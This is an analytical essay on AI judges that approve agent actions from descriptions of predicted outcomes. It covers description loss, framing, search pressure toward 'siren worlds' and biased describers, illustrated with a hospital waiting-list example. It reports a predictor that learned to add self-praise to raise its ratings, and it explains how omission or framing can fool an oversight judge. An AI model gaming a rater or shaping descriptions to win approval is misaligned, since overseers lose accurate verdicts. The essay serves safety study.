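# How descriptions of predicted outcomes shape a language-model judge's verdict

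## Splitting evaluation into predicting consequences and judging them

AI agents are programs that act through websites, files and other software, and their developers often want to check an action before the agent takes it. One way is to divide the check between two models. A consequence predictor takes the situation and the proposed action and predicts what will happen. A language-model judge then reads an account of the predicted outcome and scores the outcome or decides whether to accept it. Developers can use this arrangement to pick the best of several actions, or as a predictive guardrail, a safety check that may block an agent's next action based on its predicted consequences.

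The judge reads only a description of the predicted outcome, and that description can lead it to a wrong verdict even when the prediction is right.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system how to shorten its waiting list. The system proposes a plan that would cut the average wait from 30 weeks to 18, partly by removing patients who did not answer an online message. This plan is the proposed action. The predictor uses the plan and the facts about the hospital to work out a predicted state: who gets treatment and when, who stays on the list, and who drops off it. A describer, often the predictor itself, then turns that state into an outcome description, which is a text, caption or record for the judge. The judge reads the description and returns a verdict.

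Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, put a bound on how far such a pipeline can stray. Let q̂ be the score that the pipeline gives an action and Q the reward that the action would earn on average, with rewards between 0 and 1. Then

|q̂ − Q| ≤ min(1, H × ε_sim) + ε_eval

Here H is the number of stages in the predicted process, ε_sim is the predictor's largest error in any one stage, and ε_eval is the evaluator's largest error on any outcome. The evaluator reads the predicted end state directly, so the formula has no term for a description. If the evaluator instead reads a describer's account of the end state, any error the description causes is counted in ε_eval, and a judge with flawless values can look like a bad judge.

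The judge needs a description mostly because it cannot read the predicted state, or cannot read it in full. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the effects of actions. Some represent the future as a compact set of internal numbers that people cannot interpret directly. Others generate images, video, or maps of which regions of space will be occupied. On the web, the next state may be thousands of lines of page code, so a judge that can read only a limited amount of text needs a shorter description.

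The predictor loses some facts before anyone writes a description. Wang and colleagues point out that compression into internal numbers can lose information about a hazard, and that a model built to predict only what its task rewards may omit facts that matter for safety.

A language world model, which is a language model that predicts consequences in text, removes the need for translation but not the need to select what to describe. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state of a computer but may print nothing on the screen. A model that perfectly predicted the printed response would then give the judge an empty description. The predictor's input can also require selection. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the current state may be too large to write into one prompt,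 so the predictor may lack evidence it needs and make a worse prediction. Shortening a description can affect verdicts even when the events have already happened. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) folded the steps of finished agent runs into higher-level actions, and language models lost about 31% of the verdicts they had got right on the fuller record.

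### One outcome, three true descriptions

The verdict on the hospital plan depends on what happens to patients who don't answer an online message. Some may have recovered or moved away, but others may have no internet connection, or an old phone number, and still need the operation. Removing them from the waiting list lowers the average wait, just as treating them would. Even a predictor that foresees all of this correctly could give any of the following descriptions, each of which is true and could lead the judge to approve the plan.

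| What the judge reads | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| "The average wait falls from 30 weeks to 18." | Omission: a fact that bears on the verdict is absent |
| "The average wait falls from 30 weeks to 18. Some entries were reclassified." | Abstraction: the phrase is so general that it covers harmful and harmless cases alike |
| "The average wait falls from 30 weeks to 18. Inactive entries were cleaned up." | Framing: the fact is there, but the wording pushes the verdict |

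When the description omits the removal, the judge has no sign that anything is missing. The abstract version is easier to question, because "reclassified" could mean that the hospital moved some patients from routine to urgent or that it dropped them, and a wary judge might notice that it cannot tell which. In the framed version, a reader can work out that names came off the list, but "inactive" implies that silence means lack of need, and "cleaned up" makes the removal sound like housekeeping. The framed version is also partly abstract, since "entries" hides the fact that these are people, and real descriptions will often mix framing and abstraction in this way.

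A wrong verdict with any of these causes is a description loss, meaning that the prediction was right but the description of it caused the error. A description is sufficient if an ideal judge would reach the same verdict from it as from the full predicted state.

Prediction error is a separate problem. Suppose the predictor expects every patient who still needs care to answer the message. The description accurately reports this prediction: "The hospital removes only patients who no longer need treatment." The judge reasonably approves, but the verdict is wrong because the prediction was wrong. A longer description would only add detail about a future that will not happen, and a better predictor would not improve the three descriptions in the table.

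*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes a clear case of prediction error in the board game Diplomacy. An agent proposed several moves, a language model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the move with the best predicted result. When the model did not have the other players' moves, the predicted gain grew with the number of candidates but the gain in the real game did not, and rewording the predicted boards would not have closed that gap.

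It can be impossible to tell from the text alone whether a predictor missed a consequence or foresaw it and left it out. A predictor that missed the removals would write "The average wait falls from 30 weeks to 18", and one that foresaw them might write the same sentence. One test, where possible, is to show the judge the full predicted state. If the verdict is then correct, the description caused the error. If the verdict is still wrong, the error came from the prediction or the judge, since a judge can also misjudge a complete and accurate account.

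### Why divide the work

Splitting evaluation this way is appealing partly because predictions can be checked against what later happens. Whether an 18-week average justifies dropping some patients is a question of values, which no later observation can settle. With separate models, developers can use recorded data to improve the predictions and leave the value judgments to a model that already understands values fairly well.

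In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models have such a grasp. Members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that had long warned about advanced AI, had treated it as a hard problem to write down a function that tells valuable outcomes from worthless or terrible ones. Barnett countered that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already close to being such a function. In his view, it could judge whether an outcome is good about as reliably as an average person, and would do so openly when asked, "albeit in a text format". He expected that people could soon use a more capable model's answers as an adequate stand-in for human values. He claimed that specifying these values had become easier, but not that GPT-4 cares about them, which is a separate problem.

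Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had not thought since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks the difficulty is getting an AI system to want those things, and that a good predictive model of human approval does not make it want them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked how, concretely, good language understanding would make a superintelligence safer.

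Splitting evaluation into predicting consequences and judging them may partly answer Bensinger, because the acting system need not share human values so long as the judge does and the judge's verdict is binding. But this makes the result depend heavily on what the judge reads. In a footnote, Barnett quotes an older statement of the goal from Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, which describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. His evidence about GPT-4 concerns outcomes that someone has already put into words, and the describer has to produce those words from the physical facts.

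In a related exchange in the same discussion, one commenter compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random number and asking whoever answers what is good. Another objected that the person on the phone fails partly because they lack the context of the decision and could never be given all of it, whereas a language model built into the deciding system would have it. The objection is fair for an integrated system, but a separate judge that reads an outcome description lacks context just as the person on the phone does.

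Lee and colleagues argue against the split, at least for choosing between machine-learning programs. A predictor computes its forecast from the situation and the candidates, so the forecast adds no evidence to those inputs. The best possible rule for choosing directly from the inputs is therefore at least as good as any rule that predicts first. Lee and colleagues trained a model to choose directly, using 5,000 pairs of programs with known real scores. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models acting as judges.

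The proof concerns ideal rules with the same information. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show which of two real systems will come closer to the ideal. Their method also needs thousands of scored real runs, and a hospital can't try thousands of waiting-list plans to learn which were acceptable. In addition, users of a chooser that goes straight to the verdict have no predicted outcome to inspect.

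### A working system: WebDreamer

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, an agent that uses this pipeline to carry out tasks on websites. Trial and error is risky there because an agent cannot easily undo an order or a change to a privacy setting.

At each step of WebDreamer, a language model proposes several actions, such as clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a search box, and drops those that look irrelevant. For each remaining action, a language model describes in a few sentences how the page would change. GPT-4o then reads the task, the current page and the simulated step, and scores the step 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track, and 0 otherwise. WebDreamer averages several such scores per action, executes the action with the highest average, and starts again from the real page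 that results.

Predicting outcomes with GPT-4o before acting raised the agent's success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, a set of test websites, and from 26% to 37% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. When Gu and colleagues removed the prediction and had the judge score the proposed clicks directly, most of the gain disappeared. So writing out the consequences helped off-the-shelf models, even if an ideal judge might do as well without them. Predicting two or three steps ahead helped less than predicting one. The simulated agent began to take actions that the predicted page did not offer, and the different paths all looked roughly right.

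The prompts show where a description could lose information. Gu and colleagues warn the judge that a model predicted the page changes and that the real site may behave differently, but not that the description may leave changes out. They also trained a smaller predictor, Dreamer-7B, on about 3.1 million page changes that another model had described from before-and-after screenshots. They told that model to avoid trivial details and give a "high-level and functional description". This is sensible for finding a product, and Dreamer-7B did nearly as well as GPT-4o on live sites. But a description written this way could omit a pre-ticked box that adds a monthly charge, because the box is also a small detail on the page.

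*How To Train Your World Model* (2026) uses the same design two years later. An agent lists candidate actions, a language model predicts what the agent would observe after each, and another call to a language model rates each prediction from 1 to 10.

### Language world models by late 2026

By then the predictors had become general. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), the Qwen Team released models trained to simulate seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, search engines, web browsers and Android phones. For environments with screens, the models read and write text outlines of the interface instead of pixels. A language model scored each predicted response against the real one on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best overall score, 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Factual accuracy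 was the weakest of the five criteria.

During training, part of the predictor's reward came from a language model's ratings, and the predictor learned to add praise of its own work to its predictions, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". This praise raised the ratings without improving the simulation, so it matters for any downstream judge. The Qwen Team countered it with rule-based checks and stricter instructions for the rating model.

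In October 2026, *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models a harder test of 1,632 tasks, each requiring an exact prediction of how an environment would respond to one action. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.57% and the next best model 28.13%. The average success rate was about 43% when the action changed nothing, 27% when it changed only things it named, and 5.1% when it also changed things it did not name. The last figure overstates the weakness somewhat, because most of those tasks were long synthetic audits in which a single wrong value meant failure. Still, removing a patient from a list is an action of this type, since it may also cancel a follow-up appointment or a scan that the plan never mentions.

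Saban and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error. In 53%, at least one value contradicted the true response, which is a prediction error. In another 23%, nothing contradicted it, but the answer lacked fields or included unsupported ones. These cases are harder to classify because the benchmark scores only the answer. A missing field may mean that the model did not foresee the change, or that it foresaw the change but left it out.

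## What a description must preserve

If a describer is honest, meaning that it gains nothing from approval, most of its omissions from the predicted state are harmless. Statistics and information theory give a fairly exact account of which omissions can change a verdict and how much harm they do.

### Sufficient descriptions

Let s be a predicted state, d(s) the description of it, and V(s) the verdict that an ideal judge would reach from the full state. The description is sufficient if, for every pair of possible states s and s′,

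d(s) = d(s′) implies V(s) = V(s′)

Any way of describing outcomes sorts them into groups, one group for each description. It is sufficient if no group contains both outcomes the judge should accept and outcomes it should reject. Its granularity is how finely it sorts them.

"The average wait falls from 30 weeks to 18" fails the test if the describer would write it both for a plan that treats more patients and for one that drops patients who still need an operation. Nobody can check this by reading a single description, because it depends on what the describer writes in other cases. If the describer always mentions dropped patients, the reader can infer from the same sentence that none were dropped, and the sentence can be sufficient.

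Whether a description is sufficient also depends on what the judge has to decide. Ranking two acceptable plans requires a more detailed description than accepting or rejecting one. For a yes-or-no verdict, the shortest sufficient description is the single word "acceptable" or "unacceptable", but a describer that could always choose the correct word would make the judge unnecessary. The describer knows only roughly what the judge values, so it has to preserve distinctions that any of several possible judges might need.

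### Blackwell's ordering of information sources

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. He used "experiment" to mean any procedure whose result depends, perhaps partly by chance, on an unknown true state. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) sets out two ways to compare experiments.

One way to compare experiments is by the decisions they support. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, for any available actions and any losses they carry, a person using A can match any expected losses that a person using B can achieve. The other comparison doesn't involve losses. Economists now call B a garbling of A if someone who saw only A's result could use it, perhaps with the help of dice, to produce a substitute for B's result that has the same probabilities as B's result in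 every state.

Blackwell showed that if B is a garbling of A, then A is more informative. He could prove the converse only for two possible states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states the result in its modern form, which is that one source dominates another if and only if every decision maker who reasons correctly with probabilities does at least as well with the first source as with the second in every decision problem.

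An honest describer works from the predicted state alone, so its description is a garbling of that state, meaning it can lose information but not add any. A judge that makes the best use of what it reads therefore can't do better on average with the description than with the full state, whatever its values. For the same reason, it can't do better on average with a summary of the description than with the description itself.

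Many pairs of descriptions can't be ranked, however. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) points out that requiring all decision makers to agree is a strong condition that leaves many sources unordered. Suppose that one description gives only the average wait, another gives only the number of patients dropped without treatment, and neither figure can be worked out from the other. A judge that scores outcomes only on speed needs the first description, and a judge that scores them only on dropped patients needs the second. We can't say which description is better without knowing the judge's criteria.

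### Why reasoning cannot restore a lost distinction

If two states produce the same text, the judge receives the same input for both and cannot tell them apart. Thinking for longer or consulting copies of itself doesn't help, because the judge still has only that text. WebDreamer averages several scores, which can reduce inconsistency in a judge's scoring but cannot help it distinguish the two states.

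Information theorists express the point as the data-processing inequality. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it to a language model that receives an input X, turns it into an internal representation T, and produces an answer Ŷ to a question whose true answer is Y:

I(Ŷ; Y) ≤ I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each step can lose information about the true answer but cannot add any.

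*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the same inequality to prose descriptions of records. Its example is the "loss triangle" used in insurance, a table of how the cost of claims develops over the years. Once an analyst has condensed the table into a sentence, no model that reads only the sentence can rebuild the table. The paper also argues that language is the wrong basis for quantitative work in general. The inequality alone doesn't establish that, because a describer can include the figures that matter.

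The judge can recover a lost distinction if it has other evidence. Suppose the description reads "The list shrinks by 400 names" and there are no new referrals. The judge can tell little about removals from this, since the number of operations varies from plan to plan. But if it also has an operating schedule showing 300 operations, it can infer that the other 100 patients must have left the list some other way.

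Extra evidence can reverse which of two descriptions is more useful. Without other evidence, a vague warning that some entries may have changed would be a better guide to removals than the figure of 400, but the figure is better once the judge has the schedule. Blackwell's 1951 paper shows that if one experiment is sufficient for another, it remains so when a third, independent experiment is added to both. The schedule is not independent in this sense, because the number of operations helps to determine how far the list shrinks. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) describes work by Brooks and colleagues on a more demanding comparison, in which one source must remain preferable whatever the decision maker has already observed, including correlated evidence. A textbook, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), has an exercise with the same structure, in which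 one signal is a biased measurement of an unknown quantity and another measures only the bias. The second signal is useful only when combined with the first.

Language models can solve far fewer problems when they lose access to the original text. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built chains of model calls to solve mathematics problems. In one version, each later stage saw only the previous stage's output; in the other, it also saw the original problem. The largest difference was for gemma-3-12B, an open model, which solved 15.0% of the problems in one set without the original text and 55.5% with it. On a second set, they replaced the original problem with a placebo that kept its layout and word count but blanked out nearly all its words. The placebo recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the benefit came from the problem's content rather than the longer prompt.

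In chains with a single lossy step, showing the original problem to the stage after the loss worked better than showing it to the stage before, on all seven models tested. A judge comes after the lossy step, so giving the describer more evidence will help little if it keeps writing the same kind of summary. The size of the effect may not carry over to verdicts on outcomes, because mathematics problems have one correct answer and solving them requires nearly every quantity in the text.

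### What a lost distinction costs

Suppose that a judge reviews many hospital plans, all with the description "The average wait falls from 30 weeks to 18." A clean plan is worth +1. A plan that hides removals of patients who still need care is worth −20, and rejecting a plan is worth 0. If p is the share of plans with hidden removals, then accepting everything yields on average

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−20) = 1 − 21p

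A judge with full detail would accept only the clean plans, for an average of 1 − p.

| Share with hidden removals | Accept everything | Reject everything | Full detail | Cost of the lost detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 4% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At 4%, the judge should still accept every plan, although the missing detail removes five-sixths of the value. The break-even share is 1 in 21. Above it, the judge should reject every plan, and at 10% it forgoes 0.90 per plan. This loss is easy to overlook because no patient is harmed by a wrong approval. It consists entirely of good plans that the hospital never carries out, and it is also a description loss.

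At a share p, accepting everything causes 20p of harm, and rejecting everything loses 1 − p of benefit. The loss is the smaller of these two amounts. It is greatest at the break-even point, where they are equal and the judge has the least basis for choosing between accepting and rejecting.

These figures assume that the judge uses an accurate estimate of how common hidden removals are. If it uses 4% when the true share is 10%, it will accept every plan and lose 1.10 per plan. The figures also assume that the share stays fixed, which is doubtful if whoever writes the plans or descriptions benefits from approval.

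A vague description can be much more useful to the judge than an uninformative one. Suppose the phrase "some entries were reclassified" appears in the descriptions of 80% of plans with hidden removals and 20% of clean plans. If 4% of all plans hide removals, then about one in seven plans with the phrase does, against about one in a hundred without it. The judge should reject plans with the phrase and accept those without it. Its average then rises from 0.16 to 0.61, which is still well short of 0.96, mostly because it now rejects a fifth of the clean plans.

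None of these results depends on how much text the describer cut. The lost detail is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At a 4% share, the judge's remaining uncertainty about that answer is 0.24 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a hidden removal were worth −2 instead of −20, the description would omit the same 0.24 bits, but the expected loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.08. A describer could also cut thousands of lines of operating schedules without any loss if no entry in them would change a verdict.

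Experiments with summaries also suggest that length is a poor guide to how useful a summary is. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), small language models summarized long documents for a larger model, which then answered questions. In a test on synthetic patient records, enlarging the summarizer from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the reader from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by at most 12%. The better summarizers also wrote less, in some cases less than a quarter as much.

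With summarizers of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the system even scored 4 percentage points higher on the patient records than GPT-4o working alone. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which compares the best possible uses of two sources. Real models often do worse on long inputs, so a good summary can help them more than its omissions hurt. The summarizers had the advantage of seeing the question before they wrote, yet 30.4% of their errors were omissions of details that the answer needed. A describer lacks that guidance unless someone specifies what the judge will be looking for.

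He et al. also estimated how many bits of information about the document each token of a summary carried, and found that this correlated closely with performance. The measure is sensible when every question counts equally, but it could mislead in the hospital judge's case because a rare, disastrous fact contributes very few bits on average.

### State aliasing

A predictor's own inputs can have the same problem. *The GUI Is Not the State* (September 2026) studies models that predict the next screen of an Android phone from the current screen and a proposed action. If an agent moves a file and then opens another page, the move may no longer be visible. A predictor given only the current screen could later show the destination folder without the file.

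The paper calls this state aliasing. Two histories are aliased if they end in the same visible screen but at least one action would have different results after each (formally, different probabilities for the next screen). To test for it, the researchers ran real apps and built 800 matched pairs. The predictor sees the same screen and the same next action in both branches of a pair, but a hidden difference leads to different results. There are 200 pairs for each of four kinds of hidden state: files, the clipboard, the order of a playlist or queue, and timers. In a clipboard pair, for example, both branches show the same editor and the next action is "paste", but the pasted text differs.

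A predictor gets credit for a pair only if it predicts both branches correctly. The table shows the average over the four kinds of state for two existing predictors.

| What the predictor received | Code2World-8B | gWorld-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0% | 0% |
| Plus the full interaction history | 13% | 15% |
| Plus hidden state inferred from the history by a small trained model | 79% | 81% |
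| Plus the true hidden state | 91% | 94% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a predictor that gives one answer per input cannot match two different results. More surprisingly, the predictors in the second row could seldom use the full history, although it contained the evidence needed to tell the branches apart. On file pairs, adding the history lowered Code2World-8B's accuracy on single branches from 29% to 12%. The high scores in the last two rows are also partly due to presentation, because the researchers' software first worked out what the hidden state implied for the proposed action and gave the predictor that result in a suitable form.

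A theorem in the paper splits the predictor's error accordingly. Let H be the history, O the current screen, A the action, U any extra information supplied, and O′ the next screen. L is the predictor's average loss, measured by how little probability it gave to what really happened, and L* is the lowest average loss that anyone could achieve with the full history. Then

L − L* = I(H; O′ | O, U, A) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

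The first term measures missing information, which is what the full history would reveal about the next screen beyond what the predictor received. The second measures poor use of information, as the average distance between p, the correct probabilities given what the predictor received, and q, the probabilities the predictor assigned. Supplying the full history makes the first term zero, so the failures in the table's second row come from the second term.

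The paper concerns a predictor's inputs, and it tests no judges. In its experiments, aliasing causes prediction errors. The judge's case is an application of the same mathematics, with the predicted state S in place of the history, the description D in place of the predictor's input, and the right verdict V in place of the next screen:

judge's excess loss = I(S; V | D) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The first term measures what the description lost, and the second measures the judge's poor use of what remains. For the hospital plans with a 10% share of hidden removals, the missing information is 0.47 bits, and even an ideal judge loses 0.90 per plan without it. If a judge wrongly believes the share is 4%, the second term is only 0.05 bits, but the judge then accepts every plan and loses a further 1.10. The formula therefore identifies the source of an error but doesn't measure the resulting loss, which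 again depends on the stakes.

The result for full histories also makes it harder to interpret a test that shows a judge the full predicted state. If the judge still errs after reading thousands of lines, it may have missed the decisive fact among them. Adding just that fact to the original description is a fairer test of whether the description caused the error.

### Whether a fixed checklist could be sufficient

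Developers could try to settle what every description must preserve by having the describer report on the same list of moral features each time, such as deaths, injuries, deception, broken promises and lack of consent. By the definition above, the list would be sufficient if any two outcomes with the same entries called for the same verdict.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on a supply of general principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he bases this view on the "holism of reasons", the claim that a feature that counts in favour of one action may count against another and make no difference to a third. A promise is usually a reason to act, but perhaps not if someone extracted it under duress. An act's illegality is usually a reason against it, but it can be a reason for it when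 the point is to protest against an unjust law. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but that doesn't count in favour of doing it if the person is a torturer at work.

Similar cases would arise with a checklist for hospital plans. The entry "Patient consented to removal: yes" normally counts in a plan's favour, but it counts for much less if the hospital told patients that they would otherwise lose their place at another clinic. Two plans could therefore have identical entries and deserve opposite verdicts.

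One reply from generalists, who think that moral judgment does rest on principles, is to put the exceptions into the principle, so that the reason to act becomes a freely made promise to do something that isn't immoral. Dancy answers that such additions have no obvious stopping point, which is the more serious problem for a checklist. He also says that the absence of duress is not itself a reason to keep a promise but an "enabling condition", which allows the promise to be a reason. This second answer matters less here than in moral philosophy. The verdict depends on duress either way, so a sufficient description has to include it.

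Another reply is that changeable reasons rest on a small core of unchanging ones. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples are not ultimate reasons, and that some principles seem to hold everywhere, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. If he is right, the checklist should contain the ultimate features. But a describer may not be able to identify them without knowing the context, and someone who reports only whether the plan is unjust has already made much of the judgment.

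The most direct defence of checklists accepts that context changes what a feature is worth, but holds that the changes may still follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) attributes this reply to generalists such as McKeever, Ridge and Väyrynen. On their view, there could be a finite number of reasons and of conditions that enable or defeat them. McKeever and Ridge argue that there must be, because wise people seem to judge unfamiliar cases reliably and nobody could do so otherwise. Some particularists respond that moral wisdom is a skill that can fail in circumstances that are new enough.

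Both camps usually accept that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral fact. A complete account of the facts would therefore be sufficient, but a short one might not be. The complete account must include the past, because duress is a fact about how someone obtained a promise and may leave no trace in the outcome. The generalist argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that a finite list exists. Nobody has written that list, and it could be far too long to use.

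The philosopher Richard Holton suggests reading a principle such as "lying is wrong" as containing a hidden clause, so that it says an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it". The clause means that, given the facts, no other principle overrides this one. A checklist would need a similar last line, stating that nothing else about the outcome matters. The difficulty would remain in that line, because filling it in correctly would require the describer to recognize morally important facts that the list's designers had not thought of. Experiments would be needed to find out whether language models do this.

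Even an insufficient checklist can be useful. If one exposed three-quarters of the hidden removals in the 4% example and raised no false alarms, the judge's average would rise from 0.16 to 0.76 per plan. Developers could estimate that gain for familiar kinds of plan by checking old cases, but they would have much less basis for an estimate when a system proposed a kind of plan that no hospital had tried.

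## When descriptions are chosen or searched for approval

So far, the share of hospital plans with hidden removals has been held constant. That share rises once something selects for favourable verdicts. A describer that gains from approval can select for them, but an ordinary search through many plans can too, even if every description is honest.

### Picking the best-looking plan

Suppose again that 4% of candidate plans hide removals and that every description gives only the average wait. A judge that receives one plan at random should accept it, for an average value of 0.16. But taking names off a list is quicker than operating, so let the plans with hidden removals also show the shortest waits. If the AI system generates n plans and puts forward the one with the shortest wait, a plan with hidden removals wins whenever the pool contains one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, so accepting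 the winner is worth on average

1 − 21 × (1 − 0.96ⁿ)

| Plans in the pool | Chance that the winner hides removals | Average value of accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 8% | −0.65 |
| 5 | 18% | −2.88 |
| 20 | 56% | −10.72 |
| 100 | 98% | −19.65 |

The describer behaves the same way in every row. A judge that keeps using the 4% estimate misjudges the winner, because that estimate is accurate for the pool as a whole. If the judge knows how the search works, it should reject the winner of any pool of two or more plans, which leaves it with a score of 0. If it had the full predicted states, it could find a clean plan in almost every pool and score close to 1.

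The harm from the search depends on how waits relate to removals. If only half of the plans with removals show unusually short waits, and the rest look like clean plans, the winner from a pool of 20 is worth about −6.3. If waits are unrelated to removals, the winner's value stays at 0.16 whatever the pool size.

A pass mark can also select for harmful plans. Suppose the judge accepts any plan with a wait below some limit, and every plan with removals meets that limit. Once the limit excludes more than a sixth of the clean plans, more than 1 in 21 accepted plans contain hidden removals, and the judge would do better to reject everything. If only a third of the clean plans pass, an accepted plan is worth −1.33 on average.

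Many agents, including WebDreamer, choose actions by ranking. The Diplomacy agent had a similar problem because of prediction error, which a better predictor would have reduced. In the hospital example, however, the predictions are already correct.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) describes an extreme version of this problem. It imagines a malicious superintelligence that designs future worlds for people to inspect and must faithfully carry out whichever one they approve, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds to present. It would offer a "siren world" that looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering. There would be plenty of room to hide the suffering because a whole future is far more complicated than any set of inspection criteria.

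Armstrong then dropped the assumption of a malicious designer. Siren worlds are among the possible worlds, so an unlimited search for the world that best passes inspection could find one even if nobody designed it. The search could also find what he called a "marketing world", where no evil is deliberately hidden but everything is devoted to looking good. People in a happy world don't spend their time telling a possible observer how happy they are, so a world where people do may fare better on inspection than a happier one. Armstrong applied this to descriptions as well. If people check a summary of each world, the search will find worlds whose summaries pass, and if they add an automated check and a brief inspection, it will find worlds that pass all three.

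One commenter objected that nobody can search through whole universes, and asked how a universe could seduce someone who never sees it. Armstrong replied that people may well ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and approve it. This resembles the setup with a predictor, a describer and a judge.

A more technical objection was that the top-scoring world need not be bad. Suppose people want A but search with criterion B. The best world by B will usually differ from the best world by A, but it isn't necessarily worse than a random world that meets a lower standard. Maximizing B does no harm on average if A and B are unrelated among acceptable worlds, and it should help if B is a decent estimate of A. Armstrong answered that pursuing B tends to use up resources that A needs, so a world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Another commenter expected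 some unstated wants to be satisfied along with the stated ones.

The objection is sound, so the danger depends on the domain. Search is harmful in the hospital example because removals cause the short waits. If plans achieved short waits mainly through better scheduling, which also reduced cancelled operations, a search for short waits would improve outcomes that the description did not mention.

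Armstrong recommended searching less. People could accept the first world that is good enough, or choose among the results of a few realistic decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million possible worlds. He thought a set this small was unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions involves an AI that itself aims to pass inspection. A commenter worried that nearly successful AI systems could make attractive but bad worlds common enough for this remedy to fail.

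Searching too little is also a problem, because a small pool may contain no good plans. Suppose that one plan in ten is good and worth 1, one in a thousand looks best but is worth −20, and the rest are visibly useless and worth 0. Picking the best-looking plan from a pool of 15 then gives the highest average value, 0.48. A single random plan averages only 0.08, and the pick from a pool of 50 averages slightly below 0. Developers could find the best pool size only if they knew how common the disguised plans were, and they can't learn that from descriptions that hide the harm.

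Paul Christiano, whose earlier proposal inspired the post, asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. A developer who increases the number of candidates should therefore also use more detailed descriptions or check the winner more closely.

### Vague messages between parties with different aims

Economists have studied describers who choose their words to influence a decision. They call the better-informed party the sender and the decision-maker the receiver.

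Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what economists call cheap talk, messages that the receiver can't check and that don't themselves change the sender's payoff. In equilibrium, where neither party could gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

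In the standard example, the quality of a plan is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A judge decides how much of the plan to fund and wants the funding to equal the quality. The describer wants funding to exceed the quality by a fixed bias b, and each party's loss is the squared distance from its ideal. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the solution. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, and N intervals are possible only if

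2b × N × (N − 1) < 1

With a bias of 0.12, there are at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The judge funds the midpoint of whichever interval the describer names, 0.13 or 0.63. For a plan of quality 0.26, the describer's preferred funding is 0.38, which is equally far from both amounts, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong interval. Exact figures wouldn't work because the describer would add 0.12 if the judge accepted them, and more if the judge learned to subtract 0.12.

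A smaller bias allows more detail, but mostly about bad plans. At a bias of 0.04, the four intervals have lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, so the most favourable description covers almost half of all plans. At a bias of 0.25 or more, no message is informative. A description may therefore be abstract because the describer and the judge have different aims, and asking the describer to be more precise won't help if the judge can't check the answer.

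A yes-or-no verdict can make descriptions even less informative. If a describer benefits whenever a plan is approved, it will describe every plan in whatever words win approval. The judge then can't use the descriptions to tell the plans apart, and has to decide as if it hadn't read them.

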